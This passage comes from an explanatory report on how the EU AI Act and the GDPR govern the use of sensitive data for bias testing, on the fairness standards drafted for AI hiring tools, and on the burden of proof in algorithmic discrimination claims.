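- It covered only high-risk systems, so the developer of a dating app could not use it.
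- It covered only providers. A deployer such as the warehouse chain could not use it unless it became a provider itself.
- It was tied to the duty to examine training, validation and testing data. In van Bekkum's view, a provider could not use it to look for bias that came from the model itself, or to keep monitoring a system after release.
- The processing had to be strictly necessary. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a measure is unnecessary if a less intrusive one would still contribute effectively to the aim.

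The last point requires a provider to define which bias it is looking for and to use as little data as possible. Van Bekkum suggests testing a sample. Suppose the warehouse tool shortlists 40% of minority applicants and 50% of the others, and one applicant in five belongs to the minority. In a random sample of n people, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 0.2n + 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.8n) ≈ √(1.51 / n)

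For an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be 2.8 times the standard error. To achieve this, the provider would need to know the ethnicity of about 1,200 of the 10,000 applicants. But if a group makes up only 1% of applicants, a sample of that size would contain about 12 of its members, which is too few for a useful test. The provider may therefore need more data to test for bias against a rare group, although strict necessity limits how much it may collect.

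It is also unclear which biases justified the processing. The IAPP article, written before the Act's adoption, suggests that legislators did not mean all of them. For instance, they probably did not intend companies to collect data on trade union membership, except in very specific employment settings.

### An exception or another condition?

Article 10(5) applied "in addition to" the GDPR, which left doubt about whether it was itself a legal basis for using sensitive data or whether providers also needed a GDPR exception. In February 2025, the European Parliament's *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* described the relationship between the two laws as an open question. The GDPR seemed more restrictive, and resolving the uncertainty might take new legislation or guidance.

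Recital 63 of the Act supports the cautious reading. It states that the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data, including special categories, unless it specifically provides otherwise. Recital 70 supports the opposite reading, because it treats bias testing as serving a "substantial public interest". Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR contains an exception for processing that serves such an interest, provided that EU or national law supports it.

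The two recitals are compatible if Article 10(5) was one of the cases where the Act specifically provided otherwise. This is the better reading, since a provider that still had to find another exception would have gained nothing from Article 10(5). Van Bekkum reaches a similar conclusion, although he notes that, strictly speaking, the provision implements a GDPR exception instead of creating a new one. The European Parliament and Council largely settled the matter by calling the 2024 provision a "legal basis" in the recitals of the 2026 amendment.

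A provider must also have a lawful ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, which applies to all personal data. Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible ground, because providers will have a duty to examine data for bias. That duty does not apply until December 2027, so a provider that tests its tool before then may have to rely on its legitimate interests instead. People can object to processing on that ground, and if many do, the sample may no longer be representative.

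### From "necessary" back to "strictly necessary"

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The new article would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use sensitive data to look for bias, and it dropped the word "strictly". The Commission called its amendments technical and did no impact assessment. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected that reasoning for the whole package of digital reforms and argued that the Commission was weakening standards under the guise of simplification.

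The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, were less opposed to the extension. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported it in principle because no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might harm people. But they wanted everyone who uses the exception to show strict necessity. For systems that are not high-risk, they also wanted to limit the exception to biases with sufficiently serious effects, to prevent abuse.

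The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Both restored the strict necessity test for high-risk providers, but Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* reports that they kept a looser test for the extension. Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Article 4a has been in force since 27 July.

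| | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers, and providers of other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(5), 2024 | "strictly necessary" | Not covered |
| Commission, November 2025 | "necessary" | "necessary and proportionate" |
| EDPB and EDPS, January 2026 | Strict necessity | Strict necessity, and sufficiently serious effects |
| Council and Parliament, March 2026 | Strict necessity | "necessary and proportionate", for certain biases |
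| Article 4a, July 2026 | "strictly necessary" | "strictly necessary", for certain biases |

These versions differ less than their wording suggests, because even the Commission's draft allowed sensitive data only where other data would not work. But without the word "strictly", the supplier could have argued more easily for collecting the ethnicity of all 10,000 applicants, or for keeping the data longer.

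The final text adopts most of what the EDPB and EDPS asked for. It limits the extension to the kinds of bias that the data duty covers, and a recital gives an example of a system outside the high-risk category. It omits their separate threshold of seriousness.

Article 4a is in the Act's first chapter, which has applied since 2 February 2025, almost 18 months before the amendment came into force. The European Parliament and Council chose that date so that providers could lawfully test for bias while preparing for the high-risk duties.

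### An audit of student grants

Van Bekkum uses a fictional example based on a real audit of the Dutch Education Executive Agency. In the example, an agency pays higher grants to students who live away from their parents. To find students who give a false address, it uses an AI system that considers their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. None of these reveals ethnicity, but any of them could correlate with it. For example, minority students might more often choose a college near their family.

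Suppose the agency developed the system itself, which makes it the provider. The system is probably high-risk because it helps decide whether to reduce or reclaim a public benefit. To test it with data on ethnicity, the agency must meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1).

Condition (a) is the hardest to meet. The agency must show that it cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". Published statistics on ethnicity by postcode would not work, because they describe all residents rather than the students who receive grants. But a national statistics office might be able to help. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may receive anonymised data from a body that collected the original data lawfully.

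For a system this simple, anonymised totals might be enough to test for bias. If the agency sorts students into four types of education, five age bands and six distances, there are 120 combinations. The statistics office could report how many students of each origin fall into each combination. The agency could then calculate how its formula, or any other formula based on the same three facts, would treat each group. If the totals were enough, the agency would fail condition (a) and could not collect ethnicity data itself. The method stops working if a combination contains so few students that someone could identify them, or if a model uses hundreds of inputs.

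If the statistics office has no suitable data, the agency can go on to the other conditions:

| Condition | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| (b) Limits on re-use, up-to-date security and pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and run the test on a system that blocks copying |
| (c) Strict access controls and confidentiality | Authorise a few analysts and log each time they open the data |
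| (d) No access for other parties | Keep the data inside the agency |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Set a final date before collecting anything |
| (f) Records of why sensitive data were strictly necessary | Explain why postcode statistics and anonymised totals would not work |

Condition (d) could cause problems for small providers. The Act's recitals allow a provider to hire an outside company to check its data, but on a literal reading that company is another party and cannot see the ethnicity data. Article 4a does not define the term, and a contractor that works only on the provider's instructions may not count as another party, since the GDPR does not treat such contractors as third parties. An outside expert could avoid the problem by writing the test program and letting the agency's own staff run it.

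### Synthetic data and inferred ethnicity

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. To make them representative, a developer usually needs a sample of real data, so van Bekkum expects some providers to need the exception to create synthetic data. Synthetic records cannot add information that the sample lacked. With 12 people from a small group and a shortlisting rate of 40%, the margin of error is roughly 28 percentage points. Generating 1,000 artificial people from those 12 would make the group look larger without reducing the uncertainty.

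A supplier can create some tests without real applicants. It could write 500 CVs, give each one first a typical majority name and then a typical minority name, and compare the scores. This would show whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it rejects real minority applicants because of where they live, since both versions of each CV have the same address.

Another option is to guess ethnicity from a name or address. The earlier example of 1,000 applicants shows how large the error can be. District X was home to 160 of the 200 minority applicants and to 80 of the other 800. Suppose the supplier treats everyone from X as a minority applicant and everyone else as a majority applicant. If the tool shortlists 30% of minority applicants and 50% of the others, wherever they live, the supplier will measure these rates:

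District X: (0.30 × 160 + 0.50 × 80) / 240 = 88 / 240 ≈ 37%

Elsewhere: (0.30 × 40 + 0.50 × 720) / 760 = 372 / 760 ≈ 49%

| How the tool treats applicants | True gap | Gap measured by district |
|---|---|---|
| Marks down minority applicants everywhere | 20 points | 12 points |
| Rejects everyone from X and accepts everyone else | 70 points | 100 points |

The guess understates the gap by two-fifths in the first case and overstates it in the second. Without some real data on ethnicity, the supplier cannot tell which is happening. Better guesses, such as those combining names with addresses, would reduce the error but not remove it.

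Guessing applicants' ethnicity may still fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation belong to the special categories (case C-184/20). By the same reasoning, a file that records each applicant's probable ethnicity would also contain special category data.

Asking people directly is also difficult. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but van Bekkum notes that scholars have long debated whether people should state their own ethnicity or organisations should apply fixed criteria, such as the parents' country of birth. As the *Jyske Finans* ruling suggests, country of birth is an imperfect guide to ethnicity, and an audit that uses it may miss bias against people whose families have lived in the country for generations, such as many Roma.

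### When is a bias corrected?

Suppose the student grants agency finds that its system flags 6% of minority students and 3% of other students as possible fraudsters. It removes distance from the formula, and the figures become 4% and 3%. Condition (e) requires the agency to delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias, but Article 4a does not specify whether correcting the bias means eliminating the gap. The agency may be finished if the remaining gap reflects a lawful difference, but otherwise it needs the data to try again.

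Statistical uncertainty makes this harder. In a sample of 1,200 applicants, like the one for the warehouse tool, a corrected system might shortlist exactly half of each group, but the margin of error would still be about 7 percentage points, so a real gap could remain.

Amsterdam's bias correction seemed to work until the live pilot, which shows the risk of stopping bias testing early. If the city's first test had used special categories of personal data, the city might have deleted the data and then had to collect more to discover that the bias had reversed.

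Van Bekkum reads "detection and correction" as deliberately excluding continuous monitoring, because otherwise a provider could keep the data indefinitely. On that reading, a provider should delete the data after the test and justify any later test separately. This protects privacy, but it prevents anyone from repeating the original calculation if a rejected applicant sues two years later. The provider can partly avoid this problem by keeping the totals for each group, which are no longer personal data if the groups are large enough.

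If the provider finds no bias, it has nothing to correct, so a literal reading would let it keep the data until the retention period ends. Under the strict necessity requirement, the provider should have to delete the data sooner.

### Deployers and other systems

Article 4a(2) also allows deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems and models, to use sensitive data to look for bias if they meet all six conditions.

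In September 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the Dutch dating app Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Under the 2024 text, the company could not have used Article 10(5) to collect data on ethnicity, because dating apps are not high-risk. It can now use Article 4a(2) if it meets the conditions. But users do not have to provide the data, and the IAPP article warned that many might refuse to state their ethnicity, which would leave the company with an unrepresentative sample.

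The extension also lets the warehouse chain check whether its recruiters remove more minority applicants from the tool's shortlist, by combining their final decisions with data on ethnicity. Condition (d) forbids the chain from sending the individual records to its supplier, but it could send totals. Van Bekkum had criticised the 2024 text because providers often do not know how customers use their systems, and thought providers and deployers should have to cooperate. The amendment lets deployers test for bias but does not require them to work with providers.

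The permission may be wider for other systems than for high-risk ones. Article 4a(1) still refers to the duty to examine datasets, which is why van Bekkum thought a provider could not look for bias in the model itself. Article 4a(2) has no such reference. On a literal reading, Breeze may search its matching algorithm for bias, while the warehouse supplier may search only its data. It is hard to see why legislators would want this difference, and a court may well treat the two paragraphs alike, especially since testing data are useful only when someone looks at the model's outputs.

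The paragraph ends by stating that it creates no obligation to test. This answers one complaint by the EDPB and EDPS, who thought the word "may" in the Commission's draft left it unclear whether the duty to look for bias would now cover every system. But without an obligation to test, deployers and other providers cannot rely on legal obligation, the ground under Article 6 of the GDPR that van Bekkum considers most plausible. A private company will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests. Public bodies cannot use that ground for their official tasks, so a city council would have to show that testing is part of a task in the public interest.

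### Equality and the fear of misuse

The main argument for the exception is that organisations cannot find or correct discrimination if the law prevents them from measuring it. Buchheister (2025) concludes that the GDPR's strict requirements partly hinder protection against discrimination. The case of St George's Hospital Medical School supports this view, because nobody could calculate the share of minority applicants until the form included a question about racial origin. The EDPB and EDPS also accept that undetected bias may do wider harm than the processing needed to find it.

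Van Bekkum suggests that sensitive data might have prevented many past AI scandals. This is doubtful for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because the tax authorities already had data on nationality and used it to decide whom to investigate.

That case better supports the other side, because the authorities also kept some of this data for too long. According to the IAPP article, critics of the exception fear that organisations will abuse it, and that merely storing sensitive data threatens privacy and can lead to stigma or further discrimination. A leak of 1,200 applicants' ethnicity and sexual orientation could harm them even if the test was useful. Critics also argue, with some support from Amsterdam's pilot, that methods for removing bias are still immature, so people may give up some privacy without getting a fairer system.

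The risk that companies will use bias testing as a pretext seems greatest outside the high-risk category. The company behind a shopping app could claim to need its customers' ethnicity for bias testing and then use the data to target advertisements. Condition (b) requires technical limits on such re-use, and condition (f) requires the company to record its reasons. But the company decides whether the processing is strictly necessary, and Article 4a does not require it to get permission first. The EDPB and EDPS stress that national data protection authorities have the main responsibility for supervising this processing. In practice, an authority may learn of it only after a complaint or a leak.

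## Technical standards and fairness measures, 2023 to 2026

Even if the supplier of the warehouse tool may lawfully use data on ethnicity, it still has to decide what to compare between groups and how large a gap to accept. The Act specifies neither and leaves both to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

### How a standard fills in the law

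Since 1985, the EU has regulated products through legislation that sets out what a product must achieve and standards that describe how to achieve it. In February 2026 the European Commission explained the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks for a standard, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

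Article 10 requires test data to be "sufficiently representative". A standard could turn this into a procedure for calculating how many applicants over 55 a supplier needs in its test. If the supplier followed that procedure, an authority that wanted more applicants would have to show why the procedure was inadequate. Standards are voluntary, but a supplier that used its own method would have to justify it without the presumption of conformity.

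Each standard must include an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, to show which requirements it covers. The presumption of conformity does not extend to equality law.

Standards matter more because most providers assess their own systems. The Act requires no outside certifier for any use in Annex III except biometrics. According to its recitals, the legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because certifiers' experience lies in product safety and these systems pose different risks. Providers of biometric systems may also assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards, but otherwise they need an outside certifier.

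Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, counts self-assessment among three gaps in the framework. A warehouse supplier, for example, will choose the fairness measure, run the test and judge the result. A standard could limit how much of this the supplier decides alone.

### From the 2023 request to the bias draft

In May 2023, a year before the Act's adoption, the Commission requested standards from the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, had existed since 2021. The deadline was April 2025, but in September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays.

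The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. It requests standards in ten areas, including data, where they must cover every element of Article 10. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline too.

The quality of the drafts was part of the difficulty. The Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. It also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a way to meet the Act's quality management rules, partly because the standard uses a different concept of risk. Under the standard, a company might treat discrimination mainly as a threat to its own reputation, while the Act addresses the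 harm to the applicant.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up their work on standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the two bodies can publish a standard without the usual second vote if the vote after public consultation is positive. They also asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the drafts.

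Work on the draft bias standard, prEN 18283, began in November 2024. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, JTC 21 circulated a working draft in March 2026, and ETUC proposed more guidance on how to reduce bias. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that this draft and its companion on data quality, prEN 18284, were with the Commission and would probably go out for public consultation in September. Napolitano reports that the consultation on the bias draft opened in October.

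| Standard | Subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Opened for public comment in October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission in July 2026, still unfinished in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public comment until 30 July 2026 |

The only finished standard covers how a provider organises its work, not how the warehouse supplier should test for bias. It reached the Official Journal about nine months after its public consultation ended. At the same pace, the bias standard would arrive in autumn 2027, a few weeks before the duties begin. Skipping the second vote could save time, but the Commission may find faults that take longer to correct. The Commission may also need to extend its 2025 request, which expires on 28 February 2027.

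### Why the duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duties on listed uses such as recruitment. In November 2025, when no standard was ready, the Commission proposed to make that date depend on when standards became available. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, a transition period would have begun once standards or equivalent specifications were available. The duties on listed uses would have started by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

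Parliament and the Council fixed the start dates for the duties at their outer limits, 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Danish Standards, the delay was partly meant to give companies standards, specifications and guidelines before the duties applied. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives a similar explanation.

Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and delays by standards bodies can no longer postpone the law. But if the bias standard is late again, the duties will start without it, and providers will have to interpret "sufficiently representative" for themselves. The Commission could write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill gaps.

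The delay leaves job applicants without the Act's checks on recruitment tools for 16 more months, and the effect may last longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the 2026 amendment clarified the scope of this grace period. A provider that releases a tool in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the duties for years.

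### Four fairness measures

A standard on bias has to deal with fairness measures, formulas that compare a model's outputs or errors across groups. Napolitano describes four common measures. Each compares a fraction across groups, and a tool satisfies the measure if the fraction is the same for all of them:

| Measure | Fraction to compare |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selected applicants / all applicants |
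| Equal true positive rates | qualified applicants selected / all qualified applicants |
| Equal false positive rates | unqualified applicants selected / all unqualified applicants |
| Predictive parity | qualified applicants selected / all selected applicants |

Suppose group A has 200 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified, and group B has 100, of whom 20 are qualified. The share of qualified applicants, known as the base rate, is 50% in A and 20% in B. In both groups the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others:

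| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 100 | 8 of 80 |
| All selected applicants | 90 of 200 (45%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80 of 90 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The tool has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups, so a qualified applicant has the same chance of being selected in either. But it violates demographic parity, because it selects a much smaller share of B. It also violates predictive parity, because a third of the people selected from B are unqualified, a larger share than in the other group. A recruiter who noticed this might begin to distrust everyone from B.

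### Why the measures conflict

More careful programming would not remove this conflict. If p is a group's base rate, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate, then:

selection rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If t and f are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates is:

(t − f) × (p of A − p of B) = (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.21

This is the difference between 45% and 24%. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. When t equals f, the tool is as likely to select an unqualified applicant as a qualified one.

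For predictive parity, what matters is how many qualified people the tool selects for each unqualified one:

(t / f) × p / (1 − p)

The result is 8 × 1 = 8 for A and 8 × 0.25 = 2 for B. If the base rates differ but t and f are the same in both groups, these numbers can match for a useful tool only if it never selects an unqualified person. Meding cites Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), who proved that some fairness measures are mathematically incompatible.

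The supplier therefore has to choose. Suppose it leaves the results for A unchanged and can set a separate cut-off score for B. The numbers might look like this:

| What the supplier equalises | Selected from B | Qualified people among them | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false positive rates | 24 | 16 | 24% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
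| Selection rate | 45 | 18 | 45% | 90% | 34% | 40% |
| Share of selected who are qualified | 9 | 8 | 9% | 40% | 1% | 89% |
| *Group A, for comparison* | | | 45% | 80% | 10% | 89% |

Of the 20 qualified people in B, the tool selects 8, 16 or 18, depending on the measure. Each measure is defensible. Demographic parity may make sense if past exclusion explains why fewer people in B are qualified. Equal true positive rates protect people who can already do the job. Predictive parity gives recruiters a shortlist that is equally reliable for both groups.

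The law limits which fairness measure can be used but does not prescribe one. Demographic parity is the closest to the evidence usually used to begin a claim of indirect discrimination. But a lower cut-off for group B treats individuals differently because of their group, which may go beyond lawful positive action if the groups differ by ethnicity or sex.

The measures conflict much less when base rates are close. If 45% of B were qualified instead of 20%, the same tool would select 41.5% of B and 45% of A, and 87% of those selected from B and 89% of those selected from A would be qualified. A supplier that allowed gaps of up to five points could then satisfy all four measures. The size of the tolerated gap can therefore matter as much as the choice of measure.

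### When the labels are wrong

Three of the four measures depend on knowing who is qualified. In the warehouse archive, that information comes from the recruiters' past decisions.

Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants from B could do the job well, but prejudiced recruiters recorded only 20 of them as suitable. The tool has learned the recruiters' standards. It selects 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 people recorded as unsuitable, so its measured true and false positive rates are 80% and 10%, the same as for A.

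But 30 of those 80 people were in fact qualified, and at a rate of 10% the tool selects only three of them. It therefore selects 19 of the 50 qualified people in B, or 38%, compared with 80% in A. A supplier that relied on these error rates would certify a tool that misses most of B's qualified candidates.

Demographic parity does not use labels, so it would still show the gap between 45% and 24%, but it would show the same gap if the labels were right and B really had fewer qualified people. To tell the two situations apart, the supplier needs better evidence of ability. A standard that lets providers choose an error-rate measure should therefore require them to check the labels.

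### What the bias draft requires

According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for prEN 18283 from the German standards body DIN, the draft standard covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices in the algorithm. This scope is wider than Meding's strict reading of Article 10, under which a provider must examine only the data that go into a system. The draft standard could also cover a training objective that favours the largest group.

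Napolitano gives the fullest account of the draft's requirements. The provider must:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the Charter.
2. Choose a fairness measure for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the tolerances for error before testing.
4. Record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

Starting from the Charter would require the provider to consider grounds such as language and property, which the equality directives do not list. The draft also notes that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once.

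The provider sets the tolerances itself, as it does the test thresholds under Article 9. Napolitano mentions no maximum, so a provider might try to justify a gap of 25 points. An authority could reject the provider's reasons, but it would have no number in the standard to rely on.

According to Napolitano, a system must be shown to be acceptable and does not get the benefit of the doubt. This can make a large difference for small groups. Suppose the warehouse supplier allows a gap of ten points in true positive rates. Its tool finds 80 of 100 qualified applicants in A and 16 of 20 in B, so the measured gap is zero. The standard error of the gap is:

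√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.098

At the 95% confidence level, the true rate for B could still be about 16 points lower than for A (1.645 × 0.098 ≈ 0.16). A conventional test would find no significant difference, so the tool would pass. If the supplier had to show that the gap is below ten points, the tool would fail until the supplier tested more people. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the uncertainty would shrink to about five points and the tool would pass.

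The rule is demanding, and sensible if the draft applies it this way, because a supplier could not pass by testing very few people from a minority. However, a supplier may never find enough applicants with a rare disability to test.

The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. A hiring tool could therefore pass even if recruiters later removed more minority applicants from its shortlist. The provider may have no access to those decisions, which helps explain the weaker rule.

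DIN's description also mentions bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system. If the final standard relied on this wording alone, a company could say that it wanted a gap between groups. The reference to the Charter and the duty to justify each measure should make that difficult, and the description's statement that the draft "includes" such bias suggests that the draft is not limited to it.

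The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards may cause further trouble. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices and must not interpret the law, and a bias standard can hardly meet both criteria in full. If it prescribes one fairness measure for all recruitment tools, it comes close to deciding what discrimination means. But if providers choose the measure, two of them can test identical tools and reach opposite results. Requiring providers to give reasons for their choice is a compromise, and its value will depend on how closely authorities examine those reasons.

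### A measure for the courtroom

The statistical measure that Wachter and colleagues proposed for use in court is called conditional demographic disparity. The calculation begins with a group's share of rejected applicants and subtracts its share of accepted applicants. In the example above, the tool accepts 114 people and rejects 186:

disparity for B = 76/186 − 24/114 ≈ 41% − 21% = 20 points

Group B is clearly over-represented among the rejected. The next step is to repeat the calculation among comparable applicants and average the results, weighted by the number of people in each category. Suppose the 300 people applied for two different shifts:

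| | Night shift | Day shift |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 75 of 125 (60%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Group B selected | 6 of 10 (60%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

Within each shift, the tool selects the same share of both groups, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because most people in group B applied for the day shift, which had fewer places per applicant.

This calculation needs no labels, so it shows the gap even when records of who was suitable are prejudiced. The result is also close in form to the question a court asks in an indirect discrimination case.

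The main weakness of comparing applicants within categories is that the result depends on the categories chosen. If applicants freely chose their shift, comparing people within each shift seems fair. If recruiters steered members of group B towards the day shift, the same comparison hides the discrimination. If group B consists mostly of mothers who cannot work at night, a court would have to decide whether the shift system needs a justification. An employer could also make an ethnic gap disappear from the results by comparing applicants only within each postcode.

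Averaging can also hide a disadvantage for B in one category by offsetting it with an advantage in another. Figures for small categories are unreliable, and only ten people from B applied for the night shift here. The measure also does not set a threshold for unlawful discrimination or show whether an employer can justify a gap. A result of zero should therefore not be taken as proof that a tool is lawful.

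### Who should decide?

The choice between fairness measures is partly political, and critics doubt that private bodies should make it. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, reports the argument that CEN and CENELEC must either settle value questions themselves, which they arguably lack the legitimacy to do, or seek consensus between groups with opposing interests, which may be impossible while methods for dealing with bias remain unsettled. The bias draft avoids part of this dilemma by leaving the choice of measure to providers, but providers have even less democratic legitimacy than a standards committee.

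Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open minutes and working documents to the public. The group relied on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the court found an overriding public interest in access to them.

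The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that data protection and copyright prevented wide publication of membership lists and minutes. It said people who wanted to see them could join the work through their national standards body. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that drafts have no legal effect until it cites the finished standard, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to them. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

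The Commission responded to the charge of industry domination by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey is weak evidence of balance because its results are on a platform closed to the public and the official membership list does not record professional affiliations. An "independent" could also be a consultant with corporate clients, which was one of the complainant's concerns.

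Outside interests have some access to the standards process. ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, takes part. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

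CEN and CENELEC defended their rules in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their regulations restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate on a standard, but a finished draft goes to a public consultation, which any interested party can join through the national members. They also pointed to a public website, an online discussion group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said this was more than they usually do for other standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) confirms that people outside the national standards bodies can comment.

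During consultation, the public can see a proposal but not how it was developed. Someone reading the draft on bias can object that it only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Without the minutes or a list of participants, they cannot find out who argued for this or whether anyone proposed making such testing mandatory.

In a letter of 30 April, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to documents from the drafting process (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In her final decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable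 and would review the substance of their work. But she encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the process more transparent, and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act. Even if it follows her suggestions, the people a tool assesses will not learn how its provider defined fairness. Napolitano points out that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so an applicant has no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted.

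The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed more public control over the content of the standards. The Commission could write common specifications on fundamental rights issues that the standards fail to cover, and a new benchmarking institute could address questions that JTC 21 avoids. For recruitment tools, such a specification could set a maximum gap between groups or require evidence that the labels are sound. The Commission would still have to choose between incompatible fairness measures, but Parliament could question it about the choice, and the public could see who had made it.

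## Proof, remedies and first rulings, 2023 to 2026

A person unlawfully disadvantaged by a hiring tool can sue the employer under national equality law, with or without the Act. Proving the case is difficult because the employer and its software supplier hold nearly all the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with this problem since the 1980s, but it developed its approach in cases about pay scales and job interviews.

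### The shared burden of proof

Under the equality directives, a claimant must first establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. According to Deman, the first step in a direct discrimination claim is to show a protected characteristic, unfavourable treatment and a causal link between them. In an indirect discrimination claim, it is to identify a neutral rule and show that it is likely to disadvantage people who share a protected characteristic. The employer can then dispute the disadvantage or justify the rule.

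In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements. Their union's figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women's average pay across a relatively large number of employees is lower than men's, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. This is probably the most useful precedent against an opaque model, because the union had to show a gap in average pay but did not have to work out which supplement caused it.

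In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian firm that installed garage doors said publicly that it would not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The Court held that the statements were enough to presume direct discrimination, and that the firm could rebut the presumption by showing that its actual hiring did not match the statements.

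Written instructions to a developer could be similar evidence. In October 2026, former employees accused a start-up in Alsace of building recruitment software that discriminated against women, older people and people of African origin, according to Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026). The company rejects the accusation.

Most rejected applicants have no statistical averages or employer statements to use as evidence. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice to a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that EU law did not entitle her to find out whether the company had hired someone else. But a national court could count a complete refusal to provide information as one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination. It could also consider that the company did not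 dispute her qualifications.

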